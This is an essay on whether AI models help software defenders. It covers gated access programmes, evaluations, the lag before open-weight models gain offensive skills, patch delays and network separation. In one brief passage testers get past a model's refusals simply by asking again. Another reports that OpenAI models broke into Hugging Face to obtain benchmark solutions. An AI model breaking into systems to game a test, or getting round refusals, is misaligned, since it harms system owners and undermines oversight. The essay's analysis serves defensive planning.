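A better AI model can take over a lot of the work in software security, though it can't do much to speed up a vaccine trial. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already spend heavily on general models because customers pay for them, and recent generations have been much better at finding and fixing software flaws. If these companies supply good defences as a by-product, a government or charity that pays for a narrow tool may be wasting its money.

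### The case for waiting

The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge relied mostly on commercial general models. Zhang and colleagues report that two teams gave open-weight models extra training, and only one used the model it had trained in the contest. They give general models most of the credit for the 22 flaws that the finalists found and ordinary fuzzing missed. Fuzzing Brain's system is good evidence for this, because it found several of those flaws by adding only a general model's own attempts to ordinary fuzzing.

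Newer models have found far more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a run in October on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones and many servers. One group of AI agents picked out the 7 per cent of the code that mattered most for security. A second group searched it and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of these on isolated machines and worked out which were serious. The run ended with 948 distinct flaws that could give an ordinary user full control of a computer, and a draft patch for each. OpenAI put the cost of model use at $1.21 million, or about $1,280 per flaw.

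OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the model behind this work, on 5 November (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from earlier in the year, found only 166 such flaws with the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The comparison doesn't isolate progress in general models, because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber specifically for security. But OpenAI paid for that training itself and can sell the result, so the comparison still supports the case for waiting.

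The total overstates how much new protection the run offered. Only 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. The other 360 match the 61 that Linux developers had already patched plus the 299 that people were already reporting and discussing publicly. Even so, 588 new flaws in ten days is a lot for software that experts have studied for decades.

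### Who can use the security models?

General models often refuse security requests that could help an attacker. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now part of Daybreak, relaxes these refusals for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue covers common work such as reviewing code and testing patches, while Daybreak Red adds specially trained models for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems.

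The prices below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* and TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, except those for Blue, which come from an August article by Park on the trade site Forkast. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word.

| Access | Who can apply | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Varies by model | $30 |
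| Daybreak Red, with GPT-5.6 Cyber | Organisations only | $12.50 | $75 |
| Daybreak Red, with GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a further approval | $20 | $100 |

OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access. Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation must pass a business identity check, and Red users must log in through a central company system. GPT-6 Cyber normally also requires a list of approved internet addresses. OpenAI says its checks for individuals cover proof of identity and hardware security keys. A bank probably has most of this in place, but a water company with only one technician may have to set it up from scratch.

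Small utilities face another obstacle because an organisation may use Daybreak only for its own security work. A specialist shared by 20 water companies probably couldn't serve them all through one Daybreak account. Each company would have to qualify, or they could hire one of OpenAI's approved partners. The partners include Accenture, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*.

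The choice of tier makes a big difference for advanced work. In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 per cent under Daybreak Blue and 1.5 per cent with its normal safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports complaints from some security researchers that Blue's limits leave them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The difference should be much smaller for routine code review, which is what most small defenders need.

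Approved users have had some good results. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how two EU security bodies used models from several companies to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the findings and confirmed 95 per cent as genuine, though a genuine problem isn't always a vulnerability, as curl's maintainers found. Poland's national cyber team used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that these stopped attacks it had already seen. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. OpenAI chose which of these successes to publicise, but outsiders can check the fixes.

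### Comparing systems on the same flaws

Few evaluations directly compare cheaper or specialised systems with the most advanced models, and they test different things. The small-model figures in the table come from AISLE, a start-up that sells vulnerability repair. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes restricted access to models, reported them.

| Systems | What they had to work with | Result | Cost of model use | Errors |
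|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and a specialised patching agent | 63 planted flaws, with a proof of each | 33 and 31 flaws patched | $120 and $222 | 38% and 46% of patches that passed automatic checks were wrong |
| GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol | Linux kernel, same testing system | 948 and 166 serious flaws | $1.21 million for GPT-6 Cyber | 25% of GPT-6 Cyber's candidates not reproduced |
| Eight cheap open-weight models | Code containing a flaw that Mythos Preview had found | All eight detected it | $0.11 per million tokens for one model | No false-alarm rate in R Street's account |

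In the patching test, Claude Code fixed slightly more flaws than an agent designed for security, at about half the cost. Both ran on the same 2025 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the test compared the software around the model. But the specialised agent was very simple. The finalists' full systems correctly fixed 16 flaws that neither agent could, even though they also had to find the flaws themselves.

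A good general model evidently wasn't enough to make a good patching system, since the finalists could all use similar commercial models and their accuracy still varied widely. About 84 per cent of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, compared with 32 per cent of Theori's and 23 per cent of Fuzzing Brain's. Zhang and colleagues think the two low scores probably came from how those systems produced and submitted patches, such as running many attempts at once without removing duplicates. The teams with higher accuracy generally tested each patch against several proofs, fuzzed the repaired program, or had a model review failed attempts.

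False alarms are harder to compare. OpenAI attributed only 3 per cent of the 584 Linux candidates that agents couldn't reproduce, or fewer than 20, to mistaken analysis by the model, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. But a maintainer can't do much with a finding that nobody can reproduce.

Some makers of specialised tools argue that general models cost too much. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on tokens without realising it, and find only minor bugs. Trail of Bits makes a rival tool, and Brunson didn't describe a test on the same flaws. His figures are plausible, though. The Linux run cost about 43 cents per line of code searched, so a 150,000-line program would cost about $65,000 at that rate. A program with fewer serious flaws should cost less per line, because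 agents would have fewer exploits and patches to write.

### Can small models match Mythos?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and one of the model's best-known finds was a flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. AISLE then ran eight cheap open-weight models on what R Street calls "the same relevant code", and all eight detected the flaw. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, tiny by current standards. Another small model worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. R Street concludes that open models at least match Mythos at identifying certain flaws.

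That conclusion seems right for recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code. But when Anthropic ran Mythos, nobody could tell it which piece to examine. In the AI Cyber Challenge, 15 of the 22 flaws that the finalists found beyond fuzzing were in tasks that showed them a recent change to the program, which greatly narrowed the search. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of AI agents on realistic networks, most agents also did substantially better at attacking websites once they knew where the weak point was.

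Selecting the code in advance also hides false alarms, because a model that called every piece of code dangerous would get a perfect score on a test containing only the flawed piece. Suppose someone divides the 40 million lines of the Linux kernel into 400,000 pieces and asks a small model whether each one is dangerous. If the model wrongly flags 1 per cent of the pieces, it produces 4,000 false alarms. Checking them at four hours each would take one person 16,000 hours, or about eight working years.

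AISLE's supporters could reply that ordinary software can do the selecting. Assuming ten tokens per line, reading the whole kernel once would cost about $44 with the cheapest model AISLE tested and $5,000 with GPT-5.6 Cyber. A defender could afford to have a small model check every piece of code many times, and use a larger model only to check its warnings. AISLE also says that small open models beat models from almost every laboratory at one basic security reasoning task.

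The disagreement is mostly about whether a cheap system can discard its own false alarms. AISLE's detection result doesn't show that it can. A fairer test would give each system the whole program and the same budget, with no hints, and count the confirmed flaws and the hours people spent checking. AISLE would gain customers if small models were good enough, and Anthropic would gain if they weren't, so someone else should run the test.

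The answer may also depend on the flaw. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities, Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent. A cheaper public model can probably handle most flaws of that kind, but a defender may care most about the ones it misses.

### The same progress helps attackers

Waiting for general models to improve also gives attackers better tools. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, tests whether AI agents can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120, or about 17 and 13 per cent. The agents had two hours per task, with standard defences switched off. Success rates fell substantially with the defences on, but not to zero.

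OpenAI has since reported 48.5 per cent for GPT-6 Cyber. The company's test conditions may have differed from Berkeley's, so the increase could be smaller than it looks. There is also good reason for outside checks on ExploitGym scores, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to obtain the benchmark's solutions.

These results show that better models help defenders less if fixes take a long time to reach people's machines, but they don't show that attackers gain more than defenders. OpenAI expects that within a few years even less capable models may be able to exploit flaws once someone discloses them, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*.

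### What the model leaves undone

Besides a model, a working defence needs software to direct the model, a way to validate what it finds, a fix that the product's owner will accept, and a way to deliver that fix to the affected machines. General models supply some of these much better than others. One example is Trail of Bits' project with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices.

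Trail of Bits could buy the model, but it was poorly suited to the binary code on medical devices. Turning source code into binary usually removes the names and comments that explain what each part does. Brunson says AI struggles with binary because binary doesn't look like natural language. AI companies can spread the cost of making models better at reading binary across all their customers, so a charity has little reason to train its own large model for it.

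The need to read binary also meant that the company had to build new software to direct the model. Laboratories increasingly sell such software for ordinary source code. Daybreak, for example, includes a tool that scans code, investigates the findings and prepares patches for review. Laboratories have less reason to write software for an old infusion pump whose manufacturer sells a few thousand a year. General models can write much of it cheaply, but an expert still has to know what the pump should do.

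Validation depends on equipment as well as intelligence. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a system could usually prove a flaw by making a program crash on an ordinary computer. But a pump's software relies on signals from a motor and sensors, so a tester needs either the pump or a convincing simulation of it. The Polish team tested its router findings on real systems for a similar reason. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, says he and infrastructure operators spend a lot of time discussing validation, because the operators often have no safe way to test a patch on their unusual equipment.

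People still check the models' work even where testing is easy. In an early Linux run, OpenAI's agents reported 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of these relied on a different flaw from the one being tested. The company added an automatic check for this mistake, but its researchers still review every exploit, patch and severity rating before they contact Linux developers.

General models now draft patches quickly, but the owner needs to be able to trust a patch before using it. Zhang and colleagues describe a patch that stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours along their edges. Other patches put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop without fixing its cause. These patches came from a 2025 model, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. Someone who knows the product must still check for them. For a medical device, that is usually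 the manufacturer, which has the source code and bears much of the liability.

News reports have sometimes confused drafting a patch with fixing a flaw. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says owners patched all the flaws GPT-6 Cyber found in Linux and Firefox. But according to ETV Bharat, OpenAI had sent Linux developers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still working on other fixes. That leaves hundreds of the 948 flaws without a fix that anyone could install.

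Better models help least with delivery. When a pump's manufacturer releases an update, a technician still has to find the pump, take it away from a patient safely and check it afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged when it announced its $1 billion programme that capable models are useful only if defenders have the training and support to use them. Cleaveland makes the same point about free tools and wants to fund regional security centres that could get early access to laboratories' models and use them on behalf of many organisations. OpenAI's ban on serving outside users could prevent this unless the centres became approved partners.

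### Obsolete tools and dependent defenders

A specialised tool can go out of date quickly. Trail of Bits broke its contest tasks into small steps so that mid-range models could handle them, and a stronger model might not need the steps. If a charity had paid $1 million for that design, the design could have lost much of its value when the next model came out. This is a strong argument against grants for tools that mainly compensate for current models' weaknesses.

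The argument that general models will supply the defence without dedicated funding is much weaker against grants for testing. When OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Cyber, it kept the same testing system, which became more useful because the new model produced more for it to check. A simulated pump or a set of confirmed flaws would likewise stay useful whichever company made the next model.

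The most obvious risk of relying on laboratories is losing access to their models. In 2026 Anthropic paused its rollout of Mythos and its public model Fable 5 after a federal order barred foreign nationals from using them. R Street notes that the pause shut out all users, including American defenders. Laboratories also withdraw models for ordinary business reasons. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its programming service on 1 February 2027, less than a year after releasing it. Any hospital or utility with a tool built on it will have to switch models and retest the tool.

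Prices can change too. GPT-6 Cyber costs 60 per cent more per token read than GPT-5.6 Cyber. It may still be cheaper per flaw found if fewer of its attempts fail, but a utility with a fixed budget can't plan on that. Subsidised credits help only while they last, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that submitting the form guarantees neither funding nor model access.

Laboratories also choose what to protect. OpenAI sensibly picked Linux because billions of people depend on it, and has said it is giving a significant amount of computing power to open-source security for free. A display used in 300 pumping stations would rank much lower by that measure. In one exception, the industrial security firm Dragos used GPT-6 Cyber in a mock power plant and found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing the settings that trip circuit breakers. But Dragos already had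 the mock plant and the expertise, which most utilities don't.

Open-weight models would reduce this dependence, because a defender can keep running the same model on its own computers. DARPA's contest did little to develop that option. Zhang and colleagues say training an open-weight model was costly and uncertain, so teams had little reason to try it when commercial models were available. They suggest a separate competition track for systems that use open-weight models. A funder could justify paying for such a track as insurance, even if its systems found somewhat fewer flaws.

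### Where separate money is still needed

Companies will probably keep improving general models and ordinary code scanners without help from charities. Large software companies will buy them, and widely used open-source projects will get many free scans. More grants for such scanners would mostly pay for what others would supply anyway, and would give maintainers more reports to read.

The case for funding test equipment, expert review and installation is stronger. AI laboratories could pay for some of this, as OpenAI has promised to do, but they have no obligation to continue. Device simulators are a particularly good use of a grant because manufacturers and hospitals could share them and they become more valuable as models improve. Maintainers and small utilities need money for people's time, which a discount on tokens doesn't provide.

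Whether to fund software that directs the model is harder to decide. A funder should support it where the equipment is too unusual or the buyers too poor to attract a company, as with old medical devices. To reduce the risk that the tool becomes obsolete, the funder could require it to work with at least two companies' models and one open-weight model. The funder could then test an ordinary general agent on the developer's test cases every six months, and stop paying for the special software once the general agent did as well.

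## Can defenders be ready before offensive capability spreads?

The AI models that are best at finding and exploiting flaws usually appear first inside one company, which can limit who uses them. Later, somebody releases an open-weight model that can do the same work. The diffusion lag is the time between these two events. During the lag, defenders with access to the restricted model can find and fix flaws before most attackers have equally good tools.

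Let a be the time defenders wait for access to the restricted model, and let f, r and i be the times they need to find a flaw, repair it and install the repair. If the lag is L, defenders are ready when

a + f + r + i < L

The water company in an earlier example took 100 days to install a patch after its release. If the lag is four months, or about 120 days, defenders have less than 20 days to gain access, find the flaw and write the patch. If the lag is seven months, or about 210 days, they have up to 110.

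This condition applies while the flaw is still secret. Once a patch is public, defenders have to install it before attackers use it to build an exploit.

### How long is the lag?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the world's best models by an average of four months in general capability, measured by an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model wasn't clearly better. They used a generous test, counting an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of repeated estimates. When they required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

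The true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Laboratories also keep some of their best models private, and Epoch can't include those in its index. Keeping a model private helps defenders if the laboratory lets them use it.

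Cyber skills may spread at a different speed from general ability, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as working out what a compiled program does, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and further behind on the main network test. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

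AISI warns that these results don't predict how long open models will take to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large jumps in April 2026. A July test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, gives mixed evidence. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed model succeeded in six or seven, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 27 July as the latest planned date for releasing the model's weights.

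GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. About three months later, an open-weight model completed what may have been the same attack, though not reliably. But open models were still behind on another test. When the institutes had Kimi K3 try to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never gained full control, while the leading US models did so for 20 of them.

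The network test was also easier than a real attack. The testers had planted a route through the network, and nobody was trying to detect or stop the model, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out. But attackers can afford many failed runs. AISI estimates that a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past refusals by asking again.

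Defenders can therefore reasonably plan on four to seven months before many offensive cyber skills spread. The most advanced exploits could take longer, and an attacker who needs only one success in ten could be ready sooner.

### How long do fixes take?

An October 2026 report by IBM and Red Hat cites an average of 54.81 days to fix one class of flaw and a half-life of 358 days for another. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* that the two figures come from separate studies.

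The shorter time comes from Edgescan's *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2026). Edgescan, which tests its customers' systems, looked at serious flaws in web applications and in the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. It measured the average time from when it detected a flaw to when it confirmed the fix. Such an average can include only fixed flaws, and Edgescan's larger customers left open 37 per cent of the flaws found within a year.

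The longer time comes from Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security*. Veracode scans the code of its customers' applications and found that half of the flaws in third-party components, such as the image library, were still there after 358 days. Its figure is so much longer partly because it included minor flaws as well as serious ones.

| Study | Flaws covered | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Edgescan | Serious flaws in devices and networks | 39 days on average |
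| Edgescan | Serious flaws in applications and interfaces | 54.8 days on average |
| Edgescan | Flaws with a predicted chance of exploitation above 70% | 134.3 days on average |
| Veracode | All flaws in applications | Half fixed after 243 days |
| Veracode | Flaws in third-party components | Half fixed after 358 days |

If developers fixed third-party flaws at a constant rate, the share remaining after t days would be

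0.5^(t/358)

If the lag lasted 120 days, the shorter estimate, 79 per cent of the flaws would still be in the code when it ended. After 210 days, the longer estimate, 67 per cent would remain.

The constant rate is only an approximation. It predicts that 24 per cent of the flaws last beyond two years and 3 per cent beyond five, whereas Veracode found 31 per cent and 8 per cent. Developers probably fix the easy flaws early and leave the hard ones, so somewhat fewer than 79 per cent may remain after 120 days. But Veracode counts a flaw as fixed when it disappears from the developer's code, and a hospital that uses the application still has to install the new version.

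Installing a fix takes a lot of work when every organisation has to do it separately. For a hypothetical flaw in a common Java tool, IBM and Red Hat estimated that 285,000 applications might need attention, which would take 5.7 million engineering hours. That is 20 hours per application, even though the flaw is the same in all of them.

It isn't clear whether fixes are getting faster. SecurityBrief US's *Synack report says vulnerability testing gap widens* (2026) reports that customers of the security company Synack cut their average time to fix serious flaws by 42 days in 2025. But Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that Verizon's annual study of data breaches found the median time to install a patch had risen from 32 days. The samples differ, and organisations that pay for security testing probably fix flaws faster than those that don't.

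### Why averages mislead

If 100 hospitals need the same patch, and 90 install it in 20 days while the other ten take 400, the average is 58 days. That is less than half of even a four-month lag before offensive capability spreads, but ten hospitals are still exposed when the lag ends, and attackers can find them by scanning.

The same problem occurs inside one organisation. If a hospital has 20 machines and each has a 95 per cent chance of being patched in time, the chance that at least one isn't is

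1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

This assumes that the delays are independent. One forgotten machine may be enough for an attacker to get in, as happened at Equifax.

Edgescan's results suggest that the slowest organisations may be falling further behind. Software companies, the fastest sector, cut their average from 63 days to 53 in a year, while the average for construction companies, the slowest, rose from 104 days to 123. The earlier figures are from Help Net Security's *Download* (2025). Edgescan's customers may have changed between the two reports, but if the gap did widen, an overall average would not show it.

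Organisations also don't seem to fix the most dangerous flaws first. Edgescan's customers took much longer to fix flaws that attackers were likely to use than to fix serious application flaws in general. Edgescan thinks its customers rank flaws mainly by how much damage an attack could do, rather than by how likely an attack is. Better ranking could help a lot, since attackers use only a small share of all flaws. The security company Rapid7 counted 146 serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, when researchers published about 48,000 flaws of all kinds.

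### When both sides invest more

Better models help both attackers and defenders find software flaws, so it matters which side gains more as both improve. In a 2019 article, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at Oxford, argued that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides search software only a little, more searching mostly gives attackers flaws that defenders have missed. Once both search very thoroughly, defenders have already found nearly every flaw that attackers could find.

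A simple version shows the pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability p. If defenders remove a share s of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, attackers are left with

100 × p × (1 − s × p)

If defenders remove every flaw they find, attackers have nine usable flaws when each side finds 10 per cent, 25 when each finds half, and nine again when each finds 90 per cent. If defenders remove only half of what they find in time, those numbers rise to about 10, 38 and 50. In this model, more searching by both sides eventually helps defenders only if they remove more than half of the flaws they find in time.

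If third-party flaws have a constant half-life of 358 days, developers would fix only a third of them within seven months. For third-party software, the model implies that better discovery on both sides will help attackers until fixes get faster. The result would be less bleak if defenders fixed the most dangerous flaws first, or if both sides used similar AI models and tended to find the same flaws. The model also covers only the search for flaws, but attackers can use AI to evade existing defences too, a point emphasised in work on the adversarial discount model.

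In a 2025 report on AI's effects across cybersecurity, Andrew Lohn of CSET found many ways AI would help both attackers and defenders, and didn't reach a single verdict. He also found several things defenders could do to improve their odds. This fits the simple model, in which the outcome depends on how many fixes defenders complete as well as on the quality of the AI.

### Using the head start

Helen Toner, also of CSET, proposed in a 2025 essay that governments treat the diffusion lag as an "adaptation buffer". She argued that preventing a dangerous capability from ever spreading would require extreme controls, so it is better to assume that it will spread and use the time to prepare. This is a useful way to plan, but many public purchasing decisions take longer than four months.

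Differential access means giving defenders a capable model earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than everyone else. How a developer does this can depend on how dangerous the model is. If the model's cyber capabilities are modest, the developer can open it to everyone and offer training or subsidies to defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt it. If the model is riskier, the developer can check who applicants are, limit what each may do and monitor their use. It can restrict the most dangerous models to a few carefully chosen defenders.

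The developer also has to decide which defenders get access first. It can consider whether an organisation can keep the model secure and how many other people its work protects. A large software supplier does well on both counts, and one fix from it can protect all its customers. A small water company may be essential to its town but unable to keep the model secure, so under strict rules it would be among the last to get access. The developer or a government agency could instead run the model and test the company's systems for it.

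Several 2026 programmes follow this logic. Project Glasswing began with a small group of selected organisations, and OpenAI's Daybreak gives different users different capabilities. IBM and Red Hat run Lightwell, a service for sharing fixes to open-source software. According to Red Hat, one of its clearinghouses is open only to qualified financial firms at first, with government, healthcare and telecommunications to follow. This may be the easiest order for a launch, but it makes hospitals wait, and they are among the slowest to patch.

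In the simple model, the value of a head start depends heavily on how many flaws defenders repair in time. Suppose that, out of 100 flaws, attackers find 50, while defenders find 90 with early access or 50 without it. If defenders repair everything they find, attackers have five usable flaws with the head start and 25 without it. If defenders repair only a third of what they find in time, attackers have 35 with the head start and about 42 without it, so early access alone helps fairly little.

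Restrictions on offensive requests might also lengthen the lag. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 is good at general work but weak at writing exploits. Anthropic blocks advanced offensive requests, so Fable's outputs would contain few examples to copy. The accusation may be wrong, and Moonshot could simply have put less effort into cyber skills.

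### Do the flaws run out?

The optimistic case is that a stable program contains a limited number of flaws and defenders can scan for them first. Once defenders have removed those flaws, attackers with better models would find little. Anthropic's scanner found only a few minor vulnerabilities in curl in November, which gives this case some support.

Stronger models have kept finding more flaws in software that defenders had already searched. GPT-6 Cyber found more high-severity flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had fixed hundreds with the help of Mythos Preview. A program may still contain flaws that next year's models will find, even if this year's models can find no more.

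Developers also introduce new flaws as they change programs. If a library gains ten new flaws between scans, and each scan leads maintainers to remove 60 per cent of those present, the number left after each scan settles at about seven, whether the library started with 100 flaws or 1,000. Defenders can clear an old stock of flaws, but they then have to keep scanning as often as developers add code.

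The software company Black Duck audited 947 codebases and found that the average number of known vulnerabilities in each had risen from 280 to 581 in a year, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026). SC Media's *Open source vulnerabilities per codebase surge* reports that the average number of files per codebase rose by 74 per cent, and that Black Duck named AI coding assistants as a likely reason. After adjusting for that growth, vulnerabilities per file rose by only about a fifth. Some of the increase in known vulnerabilities may also come from old flaws that researchers had only recently published.

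Another reason for pessimism is that attackers can use every patch to find the flaw it fixes. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, says Anthropic's security team reported in June that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed Firefox and Windows flaws into working exploits within hours, at about $2,000 each. Attackers may not even have to wait for a flaw to be announced. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can build exploits from clues that are already public. If so, keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready gives less protection.

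Attackers were moving faster even before these models appeared. Rapid7 found that the median time between the publication of a serious flaw and its appearance in CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, and the average fell from 61 days to 28.5. These times cover only the few flaws that attackers used, but for those flaws a patch that takes a month is usually too late. The security company Qualys reports that 63 per cent of critical vulnerabilities were still open after seven days in 2025, up from 56 per cent in 2022.

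Faster patching would still prevent many attacks. In a survey by TuxCare, which sells patching services, 61.4 per cent of organisations that had suffered an incident involving open-source software said a patch had been available at the time (Security Today, *Unapplied Patches Drive Majority of Open Source Breaches*, 2026). For the rest, a patch may not have existed yet. Qualys calculates that attackers now exploit a flaw on average one day before it is published, so even immediate patching would often be too late.

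The events of 2026 fit the optimistic case best for software such as browsers, whose makers can find a flaw, fix it and send the update to most users themselves. Attackers had also used almost none of the flaws credited to Glasswing by November, which is encouraging. The pessimistic case is stronger for open-source projects with a backlog, where early discovery doesn't lead to an early fix, and for equipment whose owners rarely update it.

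### The attacks on Siemens controllers

SC Media reported that five US agencies, including the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned on 19 August 2026 that unidentified attackers were using AI against Siemens S7 controllers, small industrial computers that operate machinery such as pumps and valves. The agencies named water, energy, manufacturing, chemicals, food and commercial facilities as the sectors most at risk.

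The attackers used public scanning services to find controllers connected to the internet, then used AI to write attack scripts and disguise them as ordinary monitoring tools. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told SC Media that many such controllers run outdated software and have weak passwords. An attacker who finds one may not need an unknown flaw or the most advanced AI model to break in.

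The diffusion lag gives these sites little protection, because the tools for writing a script or guessing a password are already widespread and the weaknesses have existed for years. Disconnecting the controllers from the internet would help more than scanning their software for new flaws. The warning is weaker evidence about how much damage AI has caused, because SC Media doesn't report how many attacks succeeded or how well the attackers would have done without AI.

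The agencies told operators to install patches, separate their networks and monitor industrial equipment. John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, thinks the advice is good but many utilities lack the staff to follow it. He wants direct funding, shared detection tools and regional help. Gary Barlet of Illumio, which sells network separation products, says the priority should be to contain intruders once they get in.

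### Protection that needs no patch

Network separation limits which machines can communicate with each other. For example, a water company can put its controllers behind a firewall that accepts connections from only two computers in the control room. The firewall protects the controllers even if they contain flaws that nobody has found. The company only has to install it before attackers arrive, without waiting for anyone to find or fix a particular flaw.

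Disconnecting controllers from the internet also takes the same amount of work however many flaws they have. Suppose a utility has 12 controllers and each update takes eight hours. One round of updates takes 96 hours, and the next patch requires another round. If disconnecting all 12 takes 40 hours, the utility saves 56 hours in the first round and gets some protection against later flaws. Somebody still has to check occasionally that nobody has reconnected them.

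People reconnect equipment because they need remote access to it. A contractor who used to adjust a pump from home may now have to drive to the plant. The utility can allow remote access through one well-protected computer with two-factor authentication. That computer becomes the obvious target and needs prompt updates, but keeping one computer up to date is much easier than updating 12 controllers.

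Separating a network into parts doesn't stop every intruder. The simulated company in AISI's test had about 20 machines in four separate parts of a network, and the strongest models got through all four in most attempts. But the test included a planted route for them to follow, and no one was watching for intruders. In a real network, separation forces an attacker to take more steps, which gives a monitoring tool more chances to detect the attack. A small utility therefore gets more from separation if somebody, perhaps a shared service, responds to the alarms.

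Stronger logins help where attackers don't need a software flaw. Verizon found that exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way into an organisation but accounted for only 31 per cent of breaches, so even perfect patching would leave the other routes open. Two-factor authentication blocks many attempts to use a stolen password, though it does nothing against a flaw that bypasses the login.

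Safer programming languages prevent some flaws from arising. In Rust, for example, if ordinary code tries to write past the end of the space reserved for an image caption, the program stops with an error instead of overwriting other memory. Google reported in 2024 that memory flaws of this general kind had fallen from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent, after its developers began writing more of the new code in safer languages. They had left most of the old code as it was, so the decline also supports the idea that flaws in stable code gradually run out.

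Switching to a safer programming language takes much longer than separating a network. Maintainers have to rewrite and test the code, and manufacturers have to put the new version in their products. A controller from 2012 gains nothing until its owner updates or replaces it. Safer languages also don't prevent weak passwords or mistakes in a program's logic. They are a good investment for software that will still be in use in ten years, but they can't help a utility that has seven months to prepare.

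Some protection works even after an attacker gets in. Water utility staff who have practised running the pumps by hand can keep the water flowing while they restore the controllers from a clean backup. The practice takes time away from other work, but it helps whichever flaw the attacker used, and also when a storm or a bad update causes the failure.
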